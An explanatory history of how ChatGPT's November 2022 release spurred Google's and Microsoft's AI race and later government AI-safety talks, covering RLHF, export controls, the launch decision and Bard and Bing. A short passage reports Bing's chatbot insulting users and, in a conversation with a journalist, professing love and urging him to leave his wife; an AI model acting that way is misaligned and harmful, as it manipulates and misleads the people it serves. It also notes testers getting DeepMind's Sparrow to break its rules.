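# How the release of ChatGPT set off a corporate AI race and government talks on AI safety

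## AI companies and AI policy before November 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released to the public on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google had reorganised to respond and Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. Within a year, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England, and the British and American governments had announced institutes to test AI models. Some of what people later credited to ChatGPT was already under way before the launch, so judging whether it set off both the race among companies and the talks among governments depends partly on knowing what they were doing beforehand.

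### Language models, chatbots and human feedback

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text from websites, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the program estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. After "the ship sailed into the", it might give "harbour" a probability of 40%, "port" 20% and "soup" almost nothing. The training software compares each estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to software developers from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could draft essays, translate and write simple computer code, although OpenAI had not programmed it separately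 for any of these tasks.

A program that continues text does not reliably answer questions. The original GPT-3 might respond to a question with three more questions, since many web pages contain lists of them. Developers turn a language model into a chatbot by adding a text box, software that passes the conversation back to the model at each turn, and usually further training that makes the model reply as an assistant would. A company could therefore have a very good language model for years without the public noticing.

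The further training often relied on human feedback. OpenAI described its method in an early 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a modified version of GPT-3. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to score any answer, with higher scores for the kind that contractors preferred. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. Human feedback adds rather little knowledge to a model and mostly makes its existing knowledge easier to use. Because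 raters reward answers they like, they can also reward a fluent wrong answer if they do not check it.

### Technology shocks, focusing events and racing

A technology shock is a sudden advance that makes firms or states revise what they think rivals can do. The advance must be visible, because progress kept secret can't change what others think. AI had produced such a shock before ChatGPT. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), credits that result with encouraging Chinese investment and giving impetus to China's AI strategy for 2030.

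A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem and creates a chance for new policy. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea from disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes. The launch of ChatGPT fits this idea less well because it did no comparable damage on the day, and the harms it drew attention to lay mostly in the future.

Racing means developing or releasing a technology faster and less cautiously because a rival might get there first. A firm that spends more on AI because customers want it is competing, but it is racing only if it also drops a check or delay it would otherwise have kept. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race, in which each team chooses how much safety to trade for speed and the first to finish takes the prize. The danger in their model rises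 as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and a technology shock gives them that kind of information. The result assumes a winner-take-all prize, and it was far from clear in 2022 that chatbots offered one.

### The companies in autumn 2022

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft also became OpenAI's supplier of computing power and its preferred partner for turning the research into products. By the summer of 2022 Microsoft was selling GitHub Copilot, a tool that ran on an OpenAI model and suggested code to programmers. Companies were already competing commercially over language models before ChatGPT, but the customers were mainly software developers, and most people saw little of the competition.

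Google announced a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021. It became briefly famous in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine called it sentient; Google fired him in July, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. In August, Google began letting small groups try LaMDA in narrow demonstrations, but did not release it more widely. In September, DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web. DeepMind had trained it with human feedback and a list of written rules. People who tried to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind kept it as a research system.

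Google's best-known explanation for holding back dates from a staff meeting in December 2022, after ChatGPT had appeared. An employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that it had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report cited by Entrepreneur. Google needs the billions of people who use its search engine to trust its answers, according to BGR's account of the meeting, and chatbots make mistakes. The managers were defending a past decision to unhappy staff, which is a reason to discount their explanation somewhat. Dean also said that Google was looking to get the technology into real products, which suggests the restraint was more a matter of timing than of principle.

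Google also had commercial reasons for holding back that had little to do with wrong answers. Advertising on search and related services brought in about $149 billion of the $258 billion in revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported for 2021. A chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for paid links, and each answer takes more computing than an ordinary search. Even the "reputational risk" was partly a business risk, because lost trust in search would have meant lost revenue. Google therefore had both safety and profit reasons to wait, and we cannot tell from the public evidence how much each mattered. The evidence does suggest that the restraint was fragile and would last only as long as releasing a chatbot looked worse for Google than withholding it.

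Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating the most advanced ones. This is also a company's account of itself after the fact, but the choice probably hurt Anthropic commercially, since it had no search business to protect and a small firm usually gains more than a large one from being first. However, a free public chatbot is expensive to run, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. These commercial motives are inferences, and Anthropic did not cite them in its statement.

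### Rivalry and talks among governments

The fullest American statement of rivalry over AI came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals that Congress had created. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was its vice chair. They wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the commission's final report, that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing, because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. This was already fully developed competitiveness rhetoric, official language that presents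 AI as a contest a country must win, or at least not lose. In keeping with this view, the commission advised lawmakers to be cautious with new rules and to consider making existing ones more flexible, as Ritchie and colleagues recount.

Yet the same commission also proposed safety diplomacy, meaning talks and agreements between governments to reduce the risks of advanced AI. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. It also recommended a dialogue with China on how AI might turn a crisis into a war, modelled on an existing dialogue with Russia. China had resisted such a channel for nearly a decade, but the commission saw signs of interest in unofficial meetings between experts. The commission also recommended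 a standing high-level dialogue with China on emerging technology in general, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*.

The commission argued that the nuclear pledge could help even if nobody could verify it, because each side has less reason to hand launch decisions to a machine if it believes the other has not done so. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. The difference may be that a nuclear pledge asks states to give up something few of them want, while a ban would take away weapons they expect to use. Both proposals concerned armed forces. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but those talks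 did not cover the testing of commercial language models.

The United States moved from rhetoric to restriction on 7 October 2022, 54 days before the ChatGPT launch. Export controls are government limits on selling a technology abroad, and that day the Commerce Department's export-control agency issued new ones on advanced chips and chip-making tools bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the main parts:

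- Exporters needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or any controlled item destined for a Chinese supercomputer. Some chips made outside the United States fell under the rule as well.
- Sellers needed a licence to supply Chinese plants that made advanced chips, which for logic chips (the kind that calculates) meant the 16- and 14-nanometre generations or anything newer. For plants under Chinese ownership the agency would presume refusal.
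- Americans could no longer help develop or produce chips at such plants without a licence.

The rules took effect in stages up to 21 October. They directly affect AI because developers train large models on thousands of advanced chips at once. Officials justified the rules by citing China's weapons programmes, military decision-making and surveillance of its own citizens, and one official cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022), a client note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the agency's officials also tied the rules to a goal that national security adviser Jake Sullivan had set in September, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

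By July 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced a review of its China policy, and it had already restricted individual companies' trade in AI chips before it issued the October rules. It justified those rules in its press release without mentioning chatbots. These facts do not support the remark by Ritchie and colleagues that Washington was "perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT". ChatGPT played no part in the original policy, though Washington tightened the controls in 2023.

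The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, but it was not yet law. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, put duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and require chatbot providers to make clear that people were talking to a machine. A general-purpose language model did not fit this scheme well because it has no single use, and member states were already arguing over the problem in 2022. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted non-binding principles that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable, among other things. A month later the G20, which includes both China and the United States, endorsed principles drawn from them, which were also non-binding.

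The British government wanted light regulation of AI. Its National AI Strategy of 2021 set out a ten-year plan to become "a global AI superpower" and, near the end, proposed future work on catastrophic risks. In July 2022 the government published a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the paper left AI to existing regulators, who were to prefer guidance and voluntary measures and concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". It proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself, so no regulator had the job of examining a model before its release. Boris Johnson resigned as prime minister that summer, and his successor, Liz Truss, was in office for 49 days. Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for about five weeks when ChatGPT came out.

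On 16 April 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI published a report that recommended "a global summit in London by the end of 2019". Governments, industry, academics and civil society would take part on as equal a footing as possible and agree a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. The committee also drafted five principles for a code on AI. The last, quoted in the UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), would deny AI any autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The committee's members were nonetheless sceptical about superintelligent machines and thought the real risks "far more mundane". They were also concerned about Britain's standing, and warned that it might otherwise become "a passive observer". The UK Government replied on 28 June in *AI in the UK* (2018). Its response to the summit recommendation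 described its new AI offices and a support package for the industry worth up to £0.95 billion, but did not mention a summit. None had been held by the end of 2019.

State rivalry over AI and proposals for international talks both predate ChatGPT, although the rivalry is often dated from 2022. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that a competitive, zero-sum view has overtaken AI policy "since 2022", but it also includes earlier examples. It quotes Xi Jinping telling the Chinese leadership in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for the US Senate that year, with the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri may still be right that such arguments became far more common after 2022, and that politicians then used them to remove AI safety rules, few of which had existed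 before. Before ChatGPT's launch, no government had brought other governments together to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or had set up a public body to test such models.

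## The launch of ChatGPT and why it surprised people

OpenAI already had a much better model when it hurried out ChatGPT as a free chatbot in November 2022. It had finished training GPT-4 that August, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model in March 2023. It then began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, and it was still holding GPT-4 back for testing when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI's business customers were already using.

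### The decision of mid-November 2022

The most detailed report of the decision to launch ChatGPT is a Reuters article, carried by Inside Retail in June 2026, that drew on four people familiar with the events. Some OpenAI employees had been working on a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. Managers had considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, they heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to produce one quickly. One person remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

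Kevin Roose had described the same hurry in the New York Times in February 2023. He reported that the order to release a chatbot came in mid-November 2022 and that ChatGPT launched 13 days later. According to Roose, some OpenAI executives feared that a rival would upstage them with its own chatbot before GPT-4 was out. They also hoped that feedback on the older model would help them improve the new one. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) likewise connects the decision to rumours about Anthropic.

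Executives who spoke on the record gave a different account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune that a team began building the chatbot in early 2022, partly because conversation would supply a steady stream of human feedback for training (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*). Testers were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them, and released the general one as a somewhat desperate last resort. Forbes published a similar account in February 2023, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. It reported that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022, then revived it in November after the expert versions failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a wave of interest in AI.

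These accounts agree that a chatbot of some kind existed well before November and that OpenAI decided suddenly to release it on an older model. The team had been developing it for months, so it must have spent most of the two weeks preparing it for the public. The accounts differ mainly on the motive, but the two explanations could both be true. OpenAI may have put the chatbot aside because tests were disappointing, then brought it back that month because of the rumour. Disappointing tests alone don't explain a two-week deadline, so the rumour probably affected the timing. Executives also had a reason not to mention the rumour, since OpenAI promises in its charter to assist other developers rather than race them in the late stages of building human-level AI.

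But Roose, Hao and Reuters may have relied on some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also bitter rivals preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have affected people's memories. OpenAI may also have had a financial motive for the launch, because it was raising a large round of investment at the time. The company told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

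If the rumour did set the deadline, OpenAI brought the release forward by about four months because a rival might get there first, and ChatGPT was partly the product of a race between two AI developers before it drew in much larger companies. It is harder to establish what caution OpenAI gave up. Customers were already using GPT-3.5, which weakened the case for a long new round of tests, but OpenAI published nothing on ChatGPT's risks comparable to its later document on GPT-4. Managers also did not tell the board about the release beforehand. Marcus's *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* quotes Toner, who was a director at the time, as saying that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Managers may have thought the demonstration too small to mention.

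### The first two months

Altman announced ChatGPT in a few modest tweets, calling it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". Five days later he tweeted that it had passed one million users. No outsider audited OpenAI's count, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. Kahn pointed out that Facebook had needed ten months to reach the same number.

The widely cited figure of 100 million monthly users by January 2023 came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They based their estimate on data from Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). They also estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million daily visitors in January, more than double the December level. Gizmodo reported that their estimate for December was about 57 million monthly users.

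The January estimate is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gave UBS's figure as 123 million but described it as "unique visitors" in one place and "active users" in another. The two measures can differ considerably, because someone who opens a website on a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors, and someone who leaves at the login page is a visitor but not a user. The same analysts said that TikTok had taken nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. Even half of UBS's figure would have been extraordinary for a website that OpenAI had introduced so quietly.

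OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Schulman, quoted by Willison, thought the chatbot would gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity". Altman told investors in January that he would have predicted about a tenth of the hype. OpenAI may have wanted to beat Anthropic, but it is unlikely to have planned an industry-wide race, since it expected a much smaller response.

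### Why an older model came as a shock

MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) described the chatbot as "an overnight sensation" built on decades of research. People were surprised mostly by how OpenAI offered it. Anyone could open an account for free, whereas GPT-3 had mainly reached people who wrote software or used products built on it. Users could also ask for something in ordinary language, object to the answer and ask again, without learning how to word a request so that the model would continue it usefully.

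OpenAI's tests had been a poor guide to how the public would use ChatGPT, because the testers did not know what to use it for, while the public already had tasks in mind. In the first 24 hours, according to Kahn, an engineer asked it to fix his code, a food writer requested a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies and a dermatologist asked it medical questions. Students gave it their homework. Many users posted the results, and Schulman watched his Twitter feed fill with screenshots. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had attracted much less discussion, perhaps because far more jobs involve writing than making pictures.

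ChatGPT doesn't fit the definition of a technology shock very well. Other AI companies learned fairly little from the launch about what OpenAI could build, because they could already pay for access to GPT-3.5, and Google had its own chatbot. They learned much more about demand, because millions of people used ChatGPT and kept coming back even though it sometimes invented facts. Google had withheld its own system partly because mistakes might damage its reputation, and that calculation changed once a competitor was growing despite making mistakes in public.

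Investors learned that there might be a mass market, although OpenAI's accounts did not yet show a good business. The company expected less than $30 million in revenue and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022, according to documents that Kahn saw, and each use of ChatGPT cost it several cents in computing. It forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and over $1 billion for 2024. In January, buyers wanted more shares than existing shareholders were selling, at a price that reportedly valued the company at $29 billion.

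Officials could now try a large language model themselves without a technical briefing. They could also see that a company had released one to millions of people without any government examining it first. Companies had always been able to release models this way, but that was easy to overlook while most users were software developers.

The wider public's reaction to the launch is harder to measure. Pedersen (2024) offers a small piece of evidence in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*. Pedersen searched The Economist and the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail for articles that mentioned ChatGPT up to 20 May 2023, and found 91. Of the 55 that touched on education, 27 focused on the overwhelming range of things AI could do, 18 on job losses, and 19 on vulnerability, fear or threats to human existence. Only two of those 19 appeared in The Economist.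 Prominent AI researchers had also published warnings by May, so the launch alone can't account for the fear. Still, within months of the launch, readers were seeing excitement and alarm in the same coverage.

### Was the launch a focusing event?

In a much larger study, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) treat the launch as a focusing event and ask who talked about ChatGPT, when they joined in and whether they approved. They collected 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT from its launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023, written by 1.6 million users in 117 countries.

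The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each tweet as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. When one of them labelled 500 tweets by hand, the model's labels matched in 87% of cases. They also used the model to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles, then matched the occupations to an American database of the skills that different jobs require, and the countries to national scores for cultural traits such as individualism. They used statistical models to estimate how each skill or trait was related to a tweet's attitude and to the time before a user first mentioned ChatGPT, holding the other skills and traits constant.

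About 51% of the tweets were neutral and 31% positive, leaving roughly 18% negative. A fifth of the users had joined the discussion within 12 days. Programmers tended to join early. Each additional unit of programming skill that a job required was associated with a roughly 10% higher rate of joining at any given moment. People in more mathematical jobs were more likely to be positive, while people whose jobs required more writing joined later and were less likely to be positive. On 10 December, for example, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and artists responded angrily. Users in more individualistic countries joined earlier but were less positive.

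The discussion became more critical over time, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute mainly to sceptics joining rather than to enthusiasts changing their minds. People who joined later were less positive on average, which fits that explanation. However, the comparison uses one average score per user, so it cannot show whether individuals also changed their views between December and January. The researchers describe their results as associations and do not claim causation.

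They also describe the launch as an event carefully staged to create a spectacle. That is hard to reconcile with the two-week deadline, Altman's modest tweets and the surprise of OpenAI's staff. The attention seems to have come mostly from users, and it rose again in January with news of Microsoft's interest and a paid version.

The study supports only half of the idea that ChatGPT's launch was a focusing event for governments. It shows that a great many people paid attention to AI at once. Birkland's idea also requires that the attention open a chance for new policy, and tweets cannot establish what ministers and civil servants thought. The sample does not represent any country's population. The United States supplied 26% of the tweets, and China, the country that American officials worried about most, blocks Twitter, so the study provides almost no evidence about opinion there. The data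 end nine months before the Bletchley meeting. The same tweets would be compatible with a government that might have acted because voters were anxious, because its own advisers were, or because it saw an opportunity for its industry.

### Toner's criticism

One of the sharpest criticisms of the launch came from Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where she worked. The paper is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Because promises are easy to make, *Decoding Intentions* recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. A public promise can do this by making a retreat embarrassing. Other signals involve money, which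 the sender may spend upfront for good, spend upfront and later recover, or keep losing over time.

The paper applies the idea to two companies. OpenAI published a frank account of GPT-4's dangers, which researchers liked, but the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had responded to ChatGPT by trying to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had delayed releasing Claude until another company released something similar, giving up potential revenue. According to the paper, this showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

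Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that Altman reprimanded Toner by email. He complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating the company. His complaint was about the harm a director could do to her own company, which does not bear on whether Toner was right. Axios (2023) called the paper one source of the tension before the board briefly dismissed Altman that November.

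The delay seems to have set Anthropic back. The company took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, according to the Reuters article, though a smaller company might have needed much of that time anyway. The delay worked less well as a signal, because in November 2022 an outsider could not have distinguished a company that was holding back a chatbot from one that had not finished it. It also did not bind Anthropic to anything afterwards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, and two months later it again withheld a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking abilities, as described in the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

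If the later reporting is right, OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly because it had heard about Claude, which Anthropic had trained but not released. This is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts, where teams take more risks as they learn more about each other's progress. Anthropic's restraint may still have been better than an early release, which would have told everyone about Claude rather than one competitor. But a company that keeps a powerful model private can still add to the pressure on its rivals if the news leaks.

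### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI defended its approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay it published in February 2023. It expected AI eventually to become generally smarter than people, and argued that society would cope better with a series of small steps than with one large one. Releasing successive systems while the stakes were fairly low would give people a chance to try them, institutions time to adapt and lawmakers time to write rules. Developers would also learn from mistakes they would not have found in a laboratory.

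ChatGPT provides some support for this. OpenAI used data from it when training GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's own test of made-up claims about the world. That gain was not all due to ChatGPT's users, since GPT-4 was a stronger model to begin with. The timing also helps OpenAI's case. If the company had waited until March 2023, most people's first capable chatbot would have been GPT-4, and they would have faced a bigger jump in ability with less time to prepare.

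ChatGPT was a small step in capability, but it reached tens of millions of people within weeks. OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In 2019 it released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later presented this as excessive caution and contrasted it with the company's present policy of learning from each release. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disagreed and said that the staged release of GPT-2 had already been an example of that policy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. A waiting list for ChatGPT would have been a similar compromise, allowing OpenAI to learn most of what it did with less commotion.

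The case for gradual release also does not explain the two-week deadline. Learning from users is a reason to release an older model before a newer one, but that reason would have applied almost as well in January. OpenAI disagrees with Toner and her co-authors mainly about whether a release counts as small because the model is only slightly better, or whether competitors' responses must also be considered. OpenAI partly conceded the point in its essay when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it change its plans.

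Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect racing among AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would each reduce racing. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this concern. It added that recent launches had taught it that limiting publicity can do little to reduce racing when anyone can try the new ability for themselves.

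## Google's code red, Microsoft's bet and the surge of investment

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", meaning a problem serious enough to pull people off their usual work. According to the report, Google had moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop new AI products, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had held a series of meetings to redirect the company's AI strategy. OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own in December 2025.

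### What Google changed

A second New York Times report, carried by Deccan Herald in January 2023, drew on a slide presentation and people who knew Google's plans. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a council of senior executives, including Jeff Dean, had met to review the company's AI projects. Pichai had also called in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019. Page and Brin met executives several times, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to the search engine. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products during 2023 and demonstrate a version of search with a chatbot. In the same week, Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts, even as it moved people towards AI.

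The planned products included an image editor, a green-screen feature for YouTube, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and several tools for programmers. When the council met, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google already expected to show some of them at its May conference. Much of the work must therefore have started before ChatGPT. Apart from the chatbot in search, the emergency probably changed when Google would release its products more than what it was building.

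According to the January report, Pichai himself declared the code red, but in March 2023 he told a New York Times podcast, "Did I issue a code red? No", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. He added that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. The New York Times' own article on the interview, *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), attributed the declaration to "someone in management".

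Pichai disputed only who had used the phrase, and The Decoder noted that he still demanded urgency. He also had reason to play the episode down, since a chief executive does not want investors to think he panicked. That June, Fortune (2023) wrote that his comments seemed meant to present the competition as a chess match. There is good evidence that managers used the phrase and that Google reorganised, but it does not establish that Pichai gave the order.

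### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI but did not give a figure. The widely cited figure of $10 billion came from press reports. Two weeks earlier, the news site Semafor had reported that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and would then own 49% of the company. Neither company confirmed those terms.

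Later accounts support the $10 billion figure. Microsoft disclosed in 2025 that it had committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI. Subtracting the $1 billion from 2019 and the roughly $2 billion it reportedly added before 2023 leaves $10 billion. But Microsoft did not pay that sum in January 2023. By the end of September 2025, it had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion. OpenAI also agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider, so much of the money came back to Microsoft as payment for computing.

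The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 October 2022, almost six weeks before ChatGPT's launch, that Microsoft was in advanced talks to increase its investment in OpenAI. The chatbot's success may have affected the price, and it surely made the deal easier to defend to shareholders and staff. Microsoft had announced 10,000 job cuts five days before the investment.

Microsoft was preparing to challenge Google in search before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 7 February 2023 the company presented a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot, and five weeks later it confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Jordi Ribas, who led the engineering work on Bing, wrote that OpenAI had shared the model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022.

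Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, hoped that Google would respond. "I want people to know that we made them dance", he told The Verge. He had clear commercial reasons, since Google handled about nine-tenths of the world's searches and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search-advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year in revenue. If chatbots made search less profitable for everyone, Google would lose a great deal and Microsoft little. Nadella's remark is good evidence that Microsoft wanted to provoke a race, but it doesn't show that Microsoft caused Google to join one, because by February Google had already been reorganising for two months.

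### Bard and Bing in public

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. An advertisement showed Bard claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such pictures in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The advertisement came out in February, when only selected testers could use Bard, although Fortune (2023) later placed the error at Bard's release in March.

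Investors may have been reacting to seeing Google behind a competitor, because one wrong sentence can't easily explain a loss ten times the size of Microsoft's reported investment. Google also gave a lacklustre presentation in Paris that day. Microsoft's demonstration contained errors too. A week later, the engineer Dmitri Brereton showed that Bing had misreported figures from the accounts of the clothing company Gap, but Microsoft's shares did not suffer in the same way. Google had worried that mistakes would hurt it more than smaller competitors in search, and this turned out to be correct.

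Some early users also reported that Bing's chatbot insulted them or insisted that the year was still 2022. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the conversation on 16 February. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the system, and on 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, though it soon began to relax these limits.

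Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, with a waiting list and only in the United States and Britain. Reviews were tepid. Pichai told the New York Times that Google had entered "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, and promised to replace Bard's underlying model, a version of LaMDA, with PaLM, a stronger model.

In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The two groups had published separately and competed for computing power for years, and DeepMind had at one time sought more independence from Google. The merger gave Google one team for its largest models. At the May conference Google announced dozens of AI features and opened Bard to about 180 countries and territories. Fortune described the features as impressive but mostly enough to keep pace with competitors. Google released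 the merged laboratory's first major model, Gemini, on 6 December 2023. A promotional video appeared to show Gemini holding a fluent spoken conversation about things it saw, but Google had produced the video using still images and written prompts.

The big companies also invested in smaller developers. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic, apparently in late 2022. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google reportedly agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. Google invested in a competitor to its own chatbot partly because Anthropic would rent Google's computers.

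Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic turned out to be very good ones. After Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, Amazon will own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The notes Amazon acquired in 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year. The sale price is $83 a share, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

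### Did the companies become less careful?

A company that moves faster is racing only if it also becomes less cautious, and Google made at least two changes relevant to its caution. It set up a fast-track review to release AI projects faster, The New York Times reported. It also planned to apply different standards to different products, according to the presentation described in Deccan Herald. For the chatbot in search, it prioritized accurate facts, safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it set "a lower bar" and would try to curb problems such as hate and dangerous content rather than prevent them.

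A faster review is not necessarily weaker, since the old process may just have been slow. The lower bar is harder to justify because it meant accepting more harm in return for earlier release. But it was a plan, and its effect depends on how strict the earlier bar was. A company that requires its chatbot never to produce hateful or false text will never release one, because no developer can fully prevent such output.

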